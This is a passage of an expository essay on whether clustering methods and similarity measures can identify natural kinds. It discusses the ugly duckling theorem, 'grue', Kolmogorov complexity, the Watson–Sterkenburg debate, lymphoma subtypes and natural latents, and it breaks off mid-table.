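y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This function keeps the students in the same order and gives each value of x a different y. But the density of y has two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98. The students form a single cluster around even odds when measured by x, but two clusters when measured by y, those who will almost certainly fail and those who will almost certainly pass.

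To see where the second peak comes from, let the variance be σ². Near any student, a small change in x changes y by y(1 − y) times as much. The density of y is therefore the density of x divided by y(1 − y). Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−x² / (2σ²) − ln y − ln(1 − y).

A peak or trough occurs where the slope of this expression is zero. The slope with respect to x is −x/σ² + 2y − 1, and 2y − 1 equals tanh(x/2), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The condition is therefore

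tanh(x/2) = x/σ².

The right-hand side is a straight line through 0 with slope 1/σ². The curve also passes through 0, with slope 1/2 there, and flattens out on both sides. If the variance is 2 or less, the line is at least as steep as the curve at 0, so they meet only there, and the density of y has a single peak at 0.5. If the variance is above 2, the line is less steep than the curve at 0, so they also cross once on each side of 0, and the density has a trough at 0.5 with a peak on each side.

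With a variance of 4, the crossings are at x = ±3.83, which correspond to probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. The density of y is about 1.53 at the peaks, nearly twice the 0.80 in the trough.

Both scales are common. Statisticians often model log-odds, and a teacher deciding who needs help would probably think in probabilities. Replacing each student's score with a percentile spreads the scores evenly from 0 to 100, so the density is constant and there are no separate clusters. A further change of scale can then produce any number of peaks.

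A completely empty gap does survive a change of scale. If no iris petal measures between 1.9 and 3.0 centimetres, and no atom lies between chlorine and argon, stretching the scale will not put one there, although it can change how wide the gap looks compared with others. This favours the realist's example of the elements, but the gap between two populations of lizards is rarely completely empty.

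Arias-Castro and Coda's theorem doesn't conflict with any of this, because it takes the density as given, much as Kleinberg's takes the distances as given. Arias-Castro and Coda mention that a density is defined relative to a *measure*, which assigns a size to each region of possible measurements. These sizes differ between log-odds and probabilities.

Fixing the scale still doesn't determine the number of clusters, as Hennig shows with a population made by mixing five bell-shaped groups. Two of the groups have the same centre, so the density has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have only a shallow dip between them, so the areas above a suitable density cutoff form three separate regions. The population can therefore have five, four or three clusters, although its distribution is completely known. Hennig also reports that for any population with a smooth distribution, there are others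 that have any number of extra peaks but are too similar to it to tell apart from data. A researcher who counts peaks has to decide which ones are too small to matter.

### Clusters for a stated purpose

Many statisticians conclude that one can't judge a clustering without knowing what it is for. In *Clustering: Science or Art?*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that researchers should stop looking for the best general-purpose method and instead catalogue clustering problems, each with its own test of success.

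Their earlier draft compares two such problems. A company may want to reduce a million items to a thousand clusters so that its recommendation system runs faster. It doesn't matter if the clusters are completely different each time, as long as the recommendations are good. A doctor looking for unknown subtypes of a disease, however, needs groups that reappear in a second sample of patients. If they didn't, that would suggest they are just noise.

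In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig lists thirteen properties that people may want clusters to have, such as small distances within groups, gaps between groups, or roughly equal sizes. Some conflict. If a website shows one picture to represent each cluster of images, every image should be close to the centre of its cluster. This would be a bad requirement for species, which can vary greatly in size and live over a wide area. Choosing different variables can also change the question. Clustering students by science marks and by humanities marks gives two different classifications, and no automatic procedure can determine which one a school should be interested in.

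None of this makes clustering arbitrary. Hennig wants researchers to state what kind of clusters they are looking for and why, so that others can criticise the choice. He also reports from his work as an adviser that researchers often discover their mistake only when they see the results, such as lots of small clusters that are useless to them. Researchers don't get to decide whether a clustering serves the purpose they have chosen. For example, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics needs to separate bacterial infections from viral ones, even if the symptoms are identical.

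Hennig goes further and objects to calling any category "natural" if the word implies that the category has special authority because it matches observer-independent reality. His examples don't establish this, because they show only that different purposes often call for different groupings, and some groupings could still serve almost every purpose. He accepts that certain categories seem inescapable, and the chemical elements are a good candidate. Chemists, doctors and swimming pool attendants have very different interests in chlorine, but a category that grouped it with argon would be of little use to any of them.

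## Can similarity be measured without choosing which properties count?

Chlorine seems to have more in common with bromine than with argon, whatever anyone's interests are. But counting all their shared properties wouldn't show this. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in his book *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that if we count every property two things share, rather than choosing which features to record as the zoologist and the vet did, the total is the same for every pair. He called this the *ugly duckling theorem*, because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

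### Three ducklings and eight properties

Suppose a nest holds three ducklings. Duckling 1 is yellow and hatched first, duckling 2 is yellow and hatched later, and duckling 3 is grey and hatched later. We can treat membership in any set of these ducklings as a property. Each duckling is either in a set or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties.

| Property | Duckling 1 | Duckling 2 | Duckling 3 |
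|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yes | yes | no |
| grey | no | no | yes |
| hatched first | yes | no | no |
| hatched later | no | yes | yes |
| yellow and hatched later | no | yes | no |
| grey or hatched first | yes | no | yes |
| yellow or grey | yes | yes | yes |
| yellow and grey | no | no | no |

Ducklings 1 and 2 share two properties, "yellow" and "yellow or grey". Ducklings 1 and 3 also share two, "grey or hatched first" and "yellow or grey". Ducklings 2 and 3 share "hatched later" and "yellow or grey". For each pair, two other properties apply to neither duckling, so every pair agrees on four of the eight properties.

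To prove this for any number of things, n, we pick two of them, x and y. The other n − 2 things form 2ⁿ⁻² sets, and we can extend each in four ways, by adding both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. This produces each of the 2ⁿ possible sets exactly once. So x and y share a quarter of all properties, or 2ⁿ⁻², and they agree on half, counting those that both lack. For the six lizards, every pair shares 16 of 64 properties. Lizard A, at 10 centimetres, therefore has as much in common with F, at 25, as with B, at 11.

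The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), except that he left out the empty set. This only reduces the number of properties that neither thing has.

Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, proves the theorem for predicates instead of sets, which avoids the possible objection that an arbitrary set of things isn't a property. A predicate, such as "is yellow", is what remains of a sentence when you remove a name. The words "yellow" and "first" distinguish four types of duckling. Combining these words with "and", "or" and "not" gives 16 predicates, one for every selection of types. Any two ducklings of different types share 4 predicates, and each satisfies 4 that the other doesn't. If we measure their resemblance by dividing the number of predicates they share by the number that at least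 one of them satisfies, it is always 4/12, or one third.

Philosophers usually discuss cases with infinitely many properties, where the proof needs extra assumptions. For example, every infinite list of predicates must have a possible predicate that means "at least one of these". Blumson argues that rejecting these assumptions does not avoid the problem, because it also arises in the finite case of three ducklings.

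### Letting some properties count more

The theorem assumes that every property counts equally. Unequal weights can restore differences in similarity. If being yellow counts three times as much as any other property, ducklings 1 and 2 have a shared total of 4 and the other pairs still have 2. But if "grey or hatched first" counts three times as much instead, ducklings 1 and 3 become the most similar pair.

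Giving rare properties more weight doesn't separate the pairs. Each pair of ducklings shares one property that exactly two ducklings have and one that all three have, so every pair still ties if a property's weight depends only on how many things have it. The same is true for any number of things.

Choosing different weights for properties can produce any table of positive similarity scores for pairs of things. If each pair's score is the weight of the property that only those two things have, and every other property has a weight of zero, then the total weight each pair shares equals its score. So the claim that some properties count more than others doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of similarities, and a realist needs a reason for particular weights.

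Goodman doubted that there was such a reason, because the importance of a property changes with context and interests. For example, which suitcases at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about where the luggage is going.

Nelson Goodman compared similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But he thought that similarity was worse off, because the word "similar" becomes redundant once we specify how two things are similar. To say that two suitcases are similar in being red is only to say that both are red.

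### Similarity, kinds and "grue"

One could try to justify the weights by saying that the important properties are those that mark out natural kinds. In the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that similarity and kind are nearly the same notion. We could say that things are more similar if they share more kinds, or define a kind as a set of things that are similar to one another. Quine found neither definition satisfactory, but thought that any change in one notion would change the other.

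The ugly duckling theorem shows that defining similarity by kinds fails if every set is a kind. Defining kinds by similarity can also fail, as an example from Goodman shows. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Every two discs share a colour, so a rule that groups things whenever each pair is similar will group all three, although no colour appears on all of them.

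Goodman's best-known example is the invented word "grue". An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green if they resemble the earlier ones in being green, but blue if they resemble them in being grue.

Goodman joked that he could guarantee that the future would be like the past, but couldn't say in what way. So we can't use similarity to justify a prediction until we have decided which similarities to rely on. He suggested that our habits of prediction may instead explain some of our standards of similarity.

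"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose we define *bleen* by swapping "green" and "blue" in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need a date to define "green", as grue if first examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

One reply is that an emerald examined today would still have been green if nobody had ever examined it. Someone who started from "grue" could answer that it would still have been grue, and therefore blue. Warren (2021) argues that this appeal to symmetry fails. Even if he is right, the reply depends on facts about what would have happened to emeralds in other circumstances, and we can't get these by counting the properties that observed emeralds share.

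The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that, because of such examples, learning from experience requires us to separate *projectible* predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from the rest. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

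Quine offered an explanation of why people find green more natural than grue. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls our sense of similarity an animal endowment that natural selection presumably produced, insofar as it helps us make successful predictions. He adds that as science develops, people replace it with standards of similarity that depend on scientific theories.

This gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity for the sorts of predictions that kept our ancestors alive. It can't be the whole justification, though, because an animal that expected emeralds to be grue would have made the same predictions until now. We can say that the animal will fail after 2100 only if we already assume that emeralds will stay green.

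### An elite minority of properties

The philosopher David Lewis accepted that properties are too plentiful to explain resemblance. He counted any set of things as a property, including sets of merely possible things. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) wrote, "Properties carve reality at the joints — and everywhere else as well". He proposed that a small minority of these properties are *natural*. Things resemble each other by sharing natural properties, which also matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so being metallic can be fairly natural even if it isn't one of the most basic properties.

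Lewis offered several accounts of what separates natural properties from the rest:

- Each perfectly natural property could correspond to a *universal*, a single entity that is wholly present in everything that has the property.
- Naturalness could be a basic fact about some sets of things that we can't explain any further.
- We could define natural properties by an objective resemblance among the things that have them.

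A realist who takes resemblance as basic can't use natural properties to explain it. The other two accounts avoid this circularity, but neither provides a way to check whether a particular property is natural.

Lewis defended the distinction by arguing that it helps with many philosophical problems, including what laws of nature are and how words get their meanings. This is a respectable kind of argument, but it is weaker if other theories can address the same problems without the distinction. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes a systematic way to revise Lewis's accounts so that they no longer need perfectly natural properties.

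Lewis took his examples of natural properties, such as charge, mass and spin, from physics. Blumson objects that everyday objects usually resemble each other in other respects. Two ducklings are similar in shape, colour and behaviour, none of which is a fundamental physical property. Lewis's less-than-perfectly natural properties are supposed to cover these similarities, but then somebody has to specify how natural each property is.

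Blumson also considers several rules for shortening the list of properties, and finds that some don't avoid the theorem. One rule keeps a property only if something has it. This removes just two of the 16 duckling predicates, the contradictory one and "grey and hatched first". Neither was true of any of the three ducklings, so every pair still has a resemblance of one third. Another rule keeps only the most specific properties, such as "yellow and hatched first". Each duckling then has exactly one property, which it shares with no other duckling, so every pair has a resemblance of zero.

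The philosopher David Armstrong defended a rule between these two extremes. He rejected negative properties such as "not yellow" and either-or properties such as "yellow or first", but kept combinations such as "yellow and first" when something has both properties. But John Bacon pointed out in 1986 that "yellow" is logically equivalent to "yellow, or both yellow and first". If "yellow" and "yellow and first" are two different properties, then "yellow" is an either-or property, and the rule excludes it. If we apply the rule strictly, nothing can have more than one property, and all resemblances are zero again.

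I.e. the difficulty comes from the wording of Armstrong's rule more than from the idea of a short list.

Armstrong could exempt cases in which one half of the "or" includes the other. Or someone could list "yellow" and "hatched first" as the only properties. Ducklings 1 and 2 then share one property and the other pairs share none. Blumson doesn't claim to have ruled out every theory of this sort. A short list can make some pairs more similar than others again, but a list of "grey" and "hatched later" would make ducklings 2 and 3 the similar pair instead, so the realist has to explain why one list is better.

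### Can logic supply the weights?

Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, since a short list is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. He gives each property a degree of *peculiarity* between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus its peculiarity. A property that applies to everything has a peculiarity of 1, so its weight is 0.

He first considers making peculiarities add up as probabilities do. Suppose red, orange, yellow and purple each have a peculiarity of 0.1. "Red or orange" and "yellow or purple" would then both have a peculiarity of 0.2, although red and orange things look alike and yellow and purple things don't. So he requires only that the peculiarity of an either-or property be at least the sum of the peculiarities of its parts, if nothing can have both. "Yellow or purple" can then have a peculiarity of 0.6 while "red or orange" stays at 0.2. His rule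 also ensures that "yellow and first" never weighs less than "yellow", and that "yellow or first" never weighs more than "yellow".

Quantities remain a problem. A 2-kilogram object is closer in mass to a 3-kilogram object than to a 10-kilogram one, so a property such as "between 1 and 4 kilograms" should be given some weight in measuring resemblance. But "between 1 and 3.5 kilograms" is more specific and must be given at least as much weight, as must infinitely many similar properties. The two lighter objects share all of these, so the total weight of the properties they share is infinite and their resemblance is undefined. Blumson acknowledges this difficulty and points out that rival theories, including those based on distance, also have trouble with infinity.

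His conditions are sensible, but they don't determine the weights, because they concern only the logical relations between predicates. Suppose some set of weights satisfies them and makes ducklings 1 and 2 the most similar pair. If we swap the roles of "yellow and hatched later" and "grey and hatched later" throughout, the logical relations stay the same. The new weights therefore also satisfy the conditions, but they make ducklings 1 and 3 the most similar pair. Blumson leaves open whether the weights represent importance to somebody, as Goodman thought, or objective naturalness, as Lewis did.

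### Weights from simplicity

Another proposal is to give more weight to properties with shorter descriptions. "Green" is shorter than "green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then", and most arbitrary sets have no description much shorter than a list of their members. This seems to favour familiar properties without relying on anyone's interests, but the length of a description depends on the language used.

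Suppose one language has the words "yellow" and "first", and another has "yellow" and "yirst". A duckling is yirst if it is yellow and hatched first, or grey and hatched later. Each language can express everything the other can, since a duckling hatched first if it is yellow and yirst, or grey and not yirst. Both languages also have "and", "or" and "not", where "not" applies only to the next word. Let each property have a weight of 1/2 if its shortest description has one word, 1/4 if it has two, and so on.

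| Ducklings | What only they share, using "first" | Total shared weight | What only they share, using "yirst" | Total shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yellow | 0.56 | yellow | 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | first or not yellow | 0.13 | yirst | 0.63 |
| 2 and 3 | not first | 0.31 | not yellow or not yirst | 0.16 |

The totals include the property that all three ducklings share, which takes four words to express in the language with "first" ("yellow or not yellow") and three in the language with "yirst" ("yellow or yirst"). Grey duckling 3 is more similar to duckling 2 than to duckling 1 in the language with "first", but much more similar to duckling 1 in the language with "yirst". Both languages use the same rule for turning length into weight, so the reversal comes entirely from their vocabulary.

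A general measure of description length, called *Kolmogorov complexity*, limits this dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. We can write a property as such a string by going through a list of things and writing 1 for each that has the property and 0 for each that doesn't. For the three ducklings, for example, being yellow is written as 110.

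The complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, the *invariance theorem* gives a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the complexities of x in the two languages.

The proof uses an *interpreter*, a program in U that can run any program written in V. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. (The interpreter must also detect where the V program starts and ends, which suitable languages make possible.) The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The constant doesn't depend on x, because the same interpreters work for every string.

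This limits how much two languages can differ in ranking large objects by complexity. If c is 1,000 bits and one string is 10,000 bits more complex than another in U, it is also more complex in V. In any language, nearly all properties also have long descriptions, because there aren't enough short ones. A thousand objects have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible properties, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits. So simplicity supports something like Lewis's idea that only a small minority of properties should carry much weight.

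It doesn't specify which minority. The constant c is fixed for each pair of languages, but the theorem sets no limit on how large it can be across pairs. For any finite set of strings, someone can design a general-purpose language with short commands for any of them. Even between two ordinary languages, c could easily be hundreds of bits. If weights halve with each extra bit, a constant of 100 allows two languages' weights for the same property to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The ducklings' eight properties are strings of only three bits, so a constant of that size permits any ranking of them.

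The order of the list matters too. If a thousand ducks are listed with the yellow ones first, "yellow" is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, which a short program can produce, while "heavier than a kilogram" may look like a random string. If the ducks are listed by weight instead, a short program can produce "heavier than a kilogram", and "yellow" may look random. The invariance theorem doesn't cover this change, because it applies to descriptions of the same string in different languages, and reordering the ducks changes the string.

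## Can clustering algorithms discover natural kinds?

Neither logic nor simplicity settles which properties matter, so researchers have to choose some before they can cluster anything. They could still check afterwards whether the resulting groups are natural kinds, but the right test depends on what natural kinds are, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What would make a cluster a kind?

Suppose a program sorts patients with painful joints into two groups by their symptoms. *Essentialists* think that the members of a natural kind share an underlying property, or essence, that nothing else has and that explains their other features. Chlorine's 17 protons, for example, explain how it reacts. On this view, the two groups of patients would be natural kinds if, say, one infection caused every case in the first group and a different infection caused every case in the second. Slater (2015)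 points out in *Natural Kindness* that this account suits chemistry better than biology, because species don't seem to have essences. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and no known gene is found in all tigers and in nothing else.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. Members of a kind tend to share many properties, though no member needs to have them all, and some causal mechanism causes these properties to occur together. In a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding and common selection pressures. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this account to medicine, where a disease mechanism can link symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis. On Boyd's account, the two groups of patients would be kinds if each had such a mechanism. Doctors might suspect a mechanism from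 a table of symptoms, but they would have to look beyond the table to find it.

Slater argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient. Every up quark has the same charge and spin, but apparently no mechanism holds these properties together. And a mechanism can be unreliable, like a thermostat that keeps a guest room warm only until the wiring fails. The philosopher Carl Craver pointed out another problem, the threat of a regress. If two patients belong to the same kind because the same kind of mechanism works in both, we need to know what makes two mechanisms the same kind.

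Slater keeps the clusters and drops the mechanism. He compares properties to five friends, Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. A cluster of properties is *cliquishly stable* if

- for many selections of properties from the cluster, a thing that has those properties probably has most of the others too; and
- this would still be true if circumstances were different in ways that matter to the science concerned.

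A group of symptoms would mark out a natural kind if a few of them reliably indicated the rest, including in other hospitals and other years. The data can show that the symptoms occurred together in the patients studied, but that might be luck. A fair roulette wheel can land on red fifty times in a row without red becoming any more likely on the next spin.

Because different sciences care about different circumstances, Slater accepts that a cluster can be a kind for one science and not for another. For example, natural selection may be slowly splitting a species of bird into a small-beaked and a large-beaked form. The species could still be a kind for conservationists, who don't need it to stay the same for a million years.

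Other philosophers give people's aims a larger role. In *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon set two conditions for natural kinds. A classification must achieve the aims scientists have for it, and its success must depend on some aspect of the world, not only on our decisions. "Canadian permanent resident" fails the second condition, because the law alone decides who is one and no research could show that the definition was mistaken. New chemical compounds and psychiatric disorders can meet it, even though they depend partly on people.

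Their account also explains why one attempt to classify organisms by clustering failed. In the 1960s, pheneticists plotted organisms in a space with one dimension per trait and treated the densest clusters as species. They wanted to classify without theory, but organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, so biologists need theory to choose which similarities to use. Ereshefsky and Reydon also deny that every kind must be a cluster. Biologists who classify by descent may treat an isolated population as a new species while its members still look just like their relatives, and clustering by traits would not separate the population from those relatives.

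Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, holds that the actual kind is whichever category best serves the aims at stake, including ethical and political aims. Different aims can favor different categories. Doctors deciding whom to treat, for example, might define a disease more broadly than researchers studying its cause. Brigandt also objects that Slater leaves out causal relations, which some kinds need in order to support explanations. He would drop the word "natural" because it hides people's role.

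### The exchange between Watson and Sterkenburg

In 2023 David Watson argued in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that people come to recognise natural kinds using clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". Mollema (2024) sets out the argument in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. Watson thinks that it doesn't matter whether a computer or a brain does the clustering, and that people formed many of their concepts by dividing what they perceived into things with names. But he rejects the stronger claim that natural kinds are whatever clustering would find under ideal conditions, because there may be kinds that no algorithm could compute.

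Tom Sterkenburg replied in the same journal with two objections. The first was that a clustering algorithm needs a distance function, so it can return natural kinds only if someone has already chosen the right data and distances. The second was that clustering has no clear standard of success, so the algorithms have no theoretical guarantee even when the distances are right. He cited Kleinberg's theorem in support.

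The objection about distances is strong, because changing the dogs' weights from kilograms to pounds in the vet example changed how they were grouped. The theorem supports the other objection less strongly, because it relies on a consistency axiom that many researchers reject. But the more modest axioms that researchers have proposed instead don't single out a method that suits every purpose either, so Sterkenburg is right that no such guarantee is available.

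Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*, agreed that it would be absurd to say that all clustering algorithms identify natural kinds, and defended the claim that some do. According to Mollema, he made two further points:

- The choice of distances and settings is part of the algorithm. Other kinds of machine learning also require someone to decide what to minimise, and an algorithm stripped of all such decisions would be empty.
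- It is too early to say that clustering has no standards of success, because its theory is still underdeveloped. Researchers can already test whether clusters are stable and whether they generalise to new data.

He then restated his claim. Any attempt to find natural kinds, he wrote, needs clustering or something close to it as "an essential component".

Treating the choices as part of the algorithm doesn't remove Sterkenburg's worry. If a biologist's decision about which genes to measure belongs to the algorithm, then the discovery depends partly on the biologist's knowledge. The restated claim is also doubtful, because chemists can identify chlorine by counting protons, which doesn't seem to involve clustering anything.

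Mollema thinks that Sterkenburg and Watson both claim too much. He argues against Sterkenburg that imperfect methods can help scientists approximate natural kinds even if there is no ideal method, and that what counts as a kind is an empirical question which no proof about algorithms can settle. He finds Watson's phrase "something very much like them" too vague, since almost any mental process that resembles clustering would make Watson's claim true. He also doubts that everyday concepts match natural kinds, because people use "water" for many liquids that contain a good deal besides H₂O. He therefore thinks Watson should claim only that we identify *kinds* by clustering, not natural kinds.

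*Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short blog post from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, gives a simpler answer, which is that clustering algorithms construct clusters and somebody else has to work out whether these are natural kinds. The post points out that Watson himself wants other methods to corroborate the clusters, for example by checking whether survival times differ between groups of patients.

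The debate tends to conflate proposing a natural kind with supporting that proposal. A clustering proposes a kind, and the proposal gains support if the clusters also predict properties that were not used to form them. Watson is right that an algorithm can propose groups nobody had thought of, but Sterkenburg is right that the proposal alone gives little reason to think those groups are natural kinds.

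### Benchmarks, convergence and stability

Li looks for a test for natural kinds that doesn't require collecting further properties. The test would have to work in any field and not depend on what people want the groups for. He examines three candidates.

The first approach is to test an algorithm on *benchmarks*, data sets for which we think we know the right groups. An algorithm that can pick out the cars in a set of photographs might deserve some trust elsewhere. But Li points out that success on one data set doesn't guarantee success on another, and that people choose the benchmarks. If they choose categories that they already consider natural, an algorithm will score well by matching their judgment.

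Li uses *convergence* to mean that an algorithm's output stabilizes as the sample grows. The statistician David Pollard proved in 1981 that k-means does this. Li objects that the proof assumes the data come from a fixed population, so it can't show that the population has natural divisions. The user also has to choose the number of groups.

Agreement between different methods isn't conclusive either, because methods that use the same distance function can share its faults. Single linkage and k-means divided the six lizards the same way when the zoologist used the logarithms of their lengths, but differently when she used centimetres.

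Li considers *stability* the most promising sign. A clustering is stable if it hardly changes when we use different data points, for example when we split the data at random and cluster each half. Unlike convergence, stability comes in degrees. Li argues that merely conventional groups would not be stable, since nothing in the data would keep them the same.

A clustering can be stable across samples even when the data contain no groups. Suppose a species of lizard has lengths spread evenly from 10 to 25 centimetres. K-means with k = 2 will cut the range near its midpoint, 17.5 centimetres, because that minimises the sum of squares. With samples of 1,000 lizards, the cut will usually fall within about 3 millimetres of this point, and the cuts from two samples will typically classify only about one lizard in a hundred differently. The division exists because the algorithm was set to produce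 two groups.

Real groups can also look unstable. If a population has three equally large and equally distant groups, and the user asks k-means for two clusters, it may merge different pairs in different samples.

The evenly spread lizards also count against Li's response to Kleinberg's theorem. He suggests giving up richness, for example by fixing the number of groups. He says this might make us miss some natural kinds but would not let conventional groupings through, because stability would exclude them. With the lizards, however, fixing the number of groups lets through a conventional grouping that stability doesn't exclude.

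### Properties that were not used

Ward's *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* traces the idea of testing a classification on other properties to the nineteenth-century philosopher and scientist William Whewell. He held that groups based on one set of characteristics should coincide with groups based on another. In his day, one school of mineralogists classified minerals by their external features and another by their chemistry. Whewell thought that either classification would be strongly supported if it led to the other.

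Ward illustrates this with fish. If biologists cluster fish by their jaws and then separately by their gills, and get the same groups, these groups will also appear when they use both sets of measurements. If the two results differ, some fish that are close together in one respect will be far apart in the other. But Whewell thought taxonomists had to start with characteristics that mattered in their field, rather than arbitrary lists of features, so his test still requires some judgement.

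Research on diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells that make antibodies (B cells), provides a good example of such a test. Patients received the same diagnosis and similar chemotherapy, but some were cured and others soon died. In 2000 Ash Alizadeh and colleagues measured the activity of thousands of genes in tumour samples and used hierarchical clustering to look for subtypes. They found two, one resembling B cells from the germinal centres of lymph nodes, where these cells mature, and the other resembling B cells that had been activated in the laboratory.

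The team then looked at how long 40 of the patients had lived, information it had not used to form the groups. After five years, 76% of the 19 patients with the germinal-centre type were alive, compared with 16% of the 21 with the activated type.

When other researchers checked the result, it did not clearly replicate at first. In 2002, Margaret Shipp and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two types among 58 patients, but Andreas Rosenwald and colleagues did find one among 240 patients. In 2003, George Wright and colleagues reanalysed Shipp's data with a stricter rule, which assigned a tumour to a type only when the match was clear, and found the difference.

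| Study | Patients | Germinal-centre type alive after five years | Activated type alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh, 2000 | 40 | 76% | 16% |
| Rosenwald, 2002 | 240 | 60% | 35% |
| Wright, 2003 (Shipp's data) | 58 | 62% | 26% |

The finding held up, but the gap was 25 percentage points in the largest study, down from 60. In that study, 52 patients were assigned to neither type, and 39% of them survived for five years.

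Both sides of the 2023 debate can find support in this case. Alizadeh's team got the two types by clustering the tumours on a set of genes characteristic of germinal-centre cells. The result therefore depended heavily on the researchers' knowledge of B cells, as Sterkenburg would expect. But that choice of genes didn't ensure that the two groups of patients would differ in survival, and the clustering drew attention to a division that doctors had not been using.

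Survival alone would still be weak evidence for two distinct kinds. If we cut the evenly spread lizards at 17.5 centimetres, the longer group will also be heavier and probably eat larger prey, although there is no boundary between the groups. Dividing any continuous range can predict new properties in this way. Whewell's further test for such cases was to line the objects up and look for a gap. Some lymphoma patients fitted neither type, which suggests that the gap between the types is not clean.

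Experiments on the cells themselves provided better evidence. In 2001 Eric Davis and colleagues found that blocking a signalling pathway called NF-κB killed laboratory-grown tumour cells of the activated type but not those of the germinal-centre type. The two types therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, as Boyd's account requires.

Even so, two may not be the right number of subtypes. In 2018 Roland Schmitz and colleagues grouped these lymphomas by their genetic changes and described four, while Bjoern Chapuy and colleagues described five.

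A test like this also works only if the property wasn't used to choose the groups. A team that tries fifty clusterings and publishes the one that best predicts survival has used survival to choose its groups. Checking the groups in new patients guards against this.

Conventionalists can reply, as they do about the periodic table, that doctors tested the lymphoma types on a property they already cared about. This limits what a single successful prediction can show. The reply weakens as a category predicts more properties that interest quite different people. Slater allows that some clusters, such as electrons, might be useful to a science no matter how its aims changed. Unlike chlorine, the lymphoma types have so far passed only a few tests, all of interest to medicine.

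## Can categories be defined by shared information instead of distance?

The two types of lymphoma became more credible when they turned out to predict how long patients lived, which nobody had used to form them. Wentworth and Lorell build a similar idea into a definition that doesn't use distance. Roughly, a category is natural for some parts of the world if you can infer it from each part and it accounts for everything those parts have in common.

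They start from a puzzle about translation, which they trace to Quine. Two models can make the same predictions about everything observable and still work differently inside. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks that a list of numbers comes from repeated rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a big, messy neural network. Alice's model explains the rolls with a *latent variable*, the die's bias, which she never observes. Nothing in Bob's network is labeled as the bias. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that Bob's model still contains her variable in some form.

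### The temperature of a gas

Suppose a sealed container holds gas that has settled to an even temperature, which we don't know. We pick two chunks of the gas that aren't too close together. The state of each chunk consists of the positions and speeds of all its molecules. Temperature is related to these states in two ways:

- *Mediation*: once we know the temperature, learning the state of one chunk doesn't help us predict the state of the other.
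- *Redundancy*: we can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent* over the two chunks. Most variables meet only one of them, or neither.

| Variable | Mediates between the chunks | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gas is above 50°C | no | yes |
| The temperature | yes | yes |
| The temperature and the result of an unrelated die roll | yes | no |
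| The full state of the first chunk | yes | no |

The top variable leaves out the chunks' exact temperature, which they share. The bottom two include information that you can't get from the second chunk.

The natural latent depends on the set-up. If the gas is in a piston that can move and exchange heat, its pressure and density are also uncertain, and learning one chunk's pressure helps us predict the other's. The natural latent then consists of temperature, pressure and density together, although any two determine the third. If two pistons containing different gases push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures, so only pressure is a natural latent across the two.

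### Mediation and redundancy in symbols

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. Two variables are *independent* if the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which, with probability 1,

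Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A simplified gas shows both conditions holding exactly. Suppose the gas is equally likely to be cold or hot. A crude instrument reads 10 or 11 for a chunk of cold gas and 20 or 21 for a chunk of hot gas, choosing at random between the two numbers each time. The pairs of readings then have these probabilities:

| | Second chunk: 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First chunk: 10** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
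| **11** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
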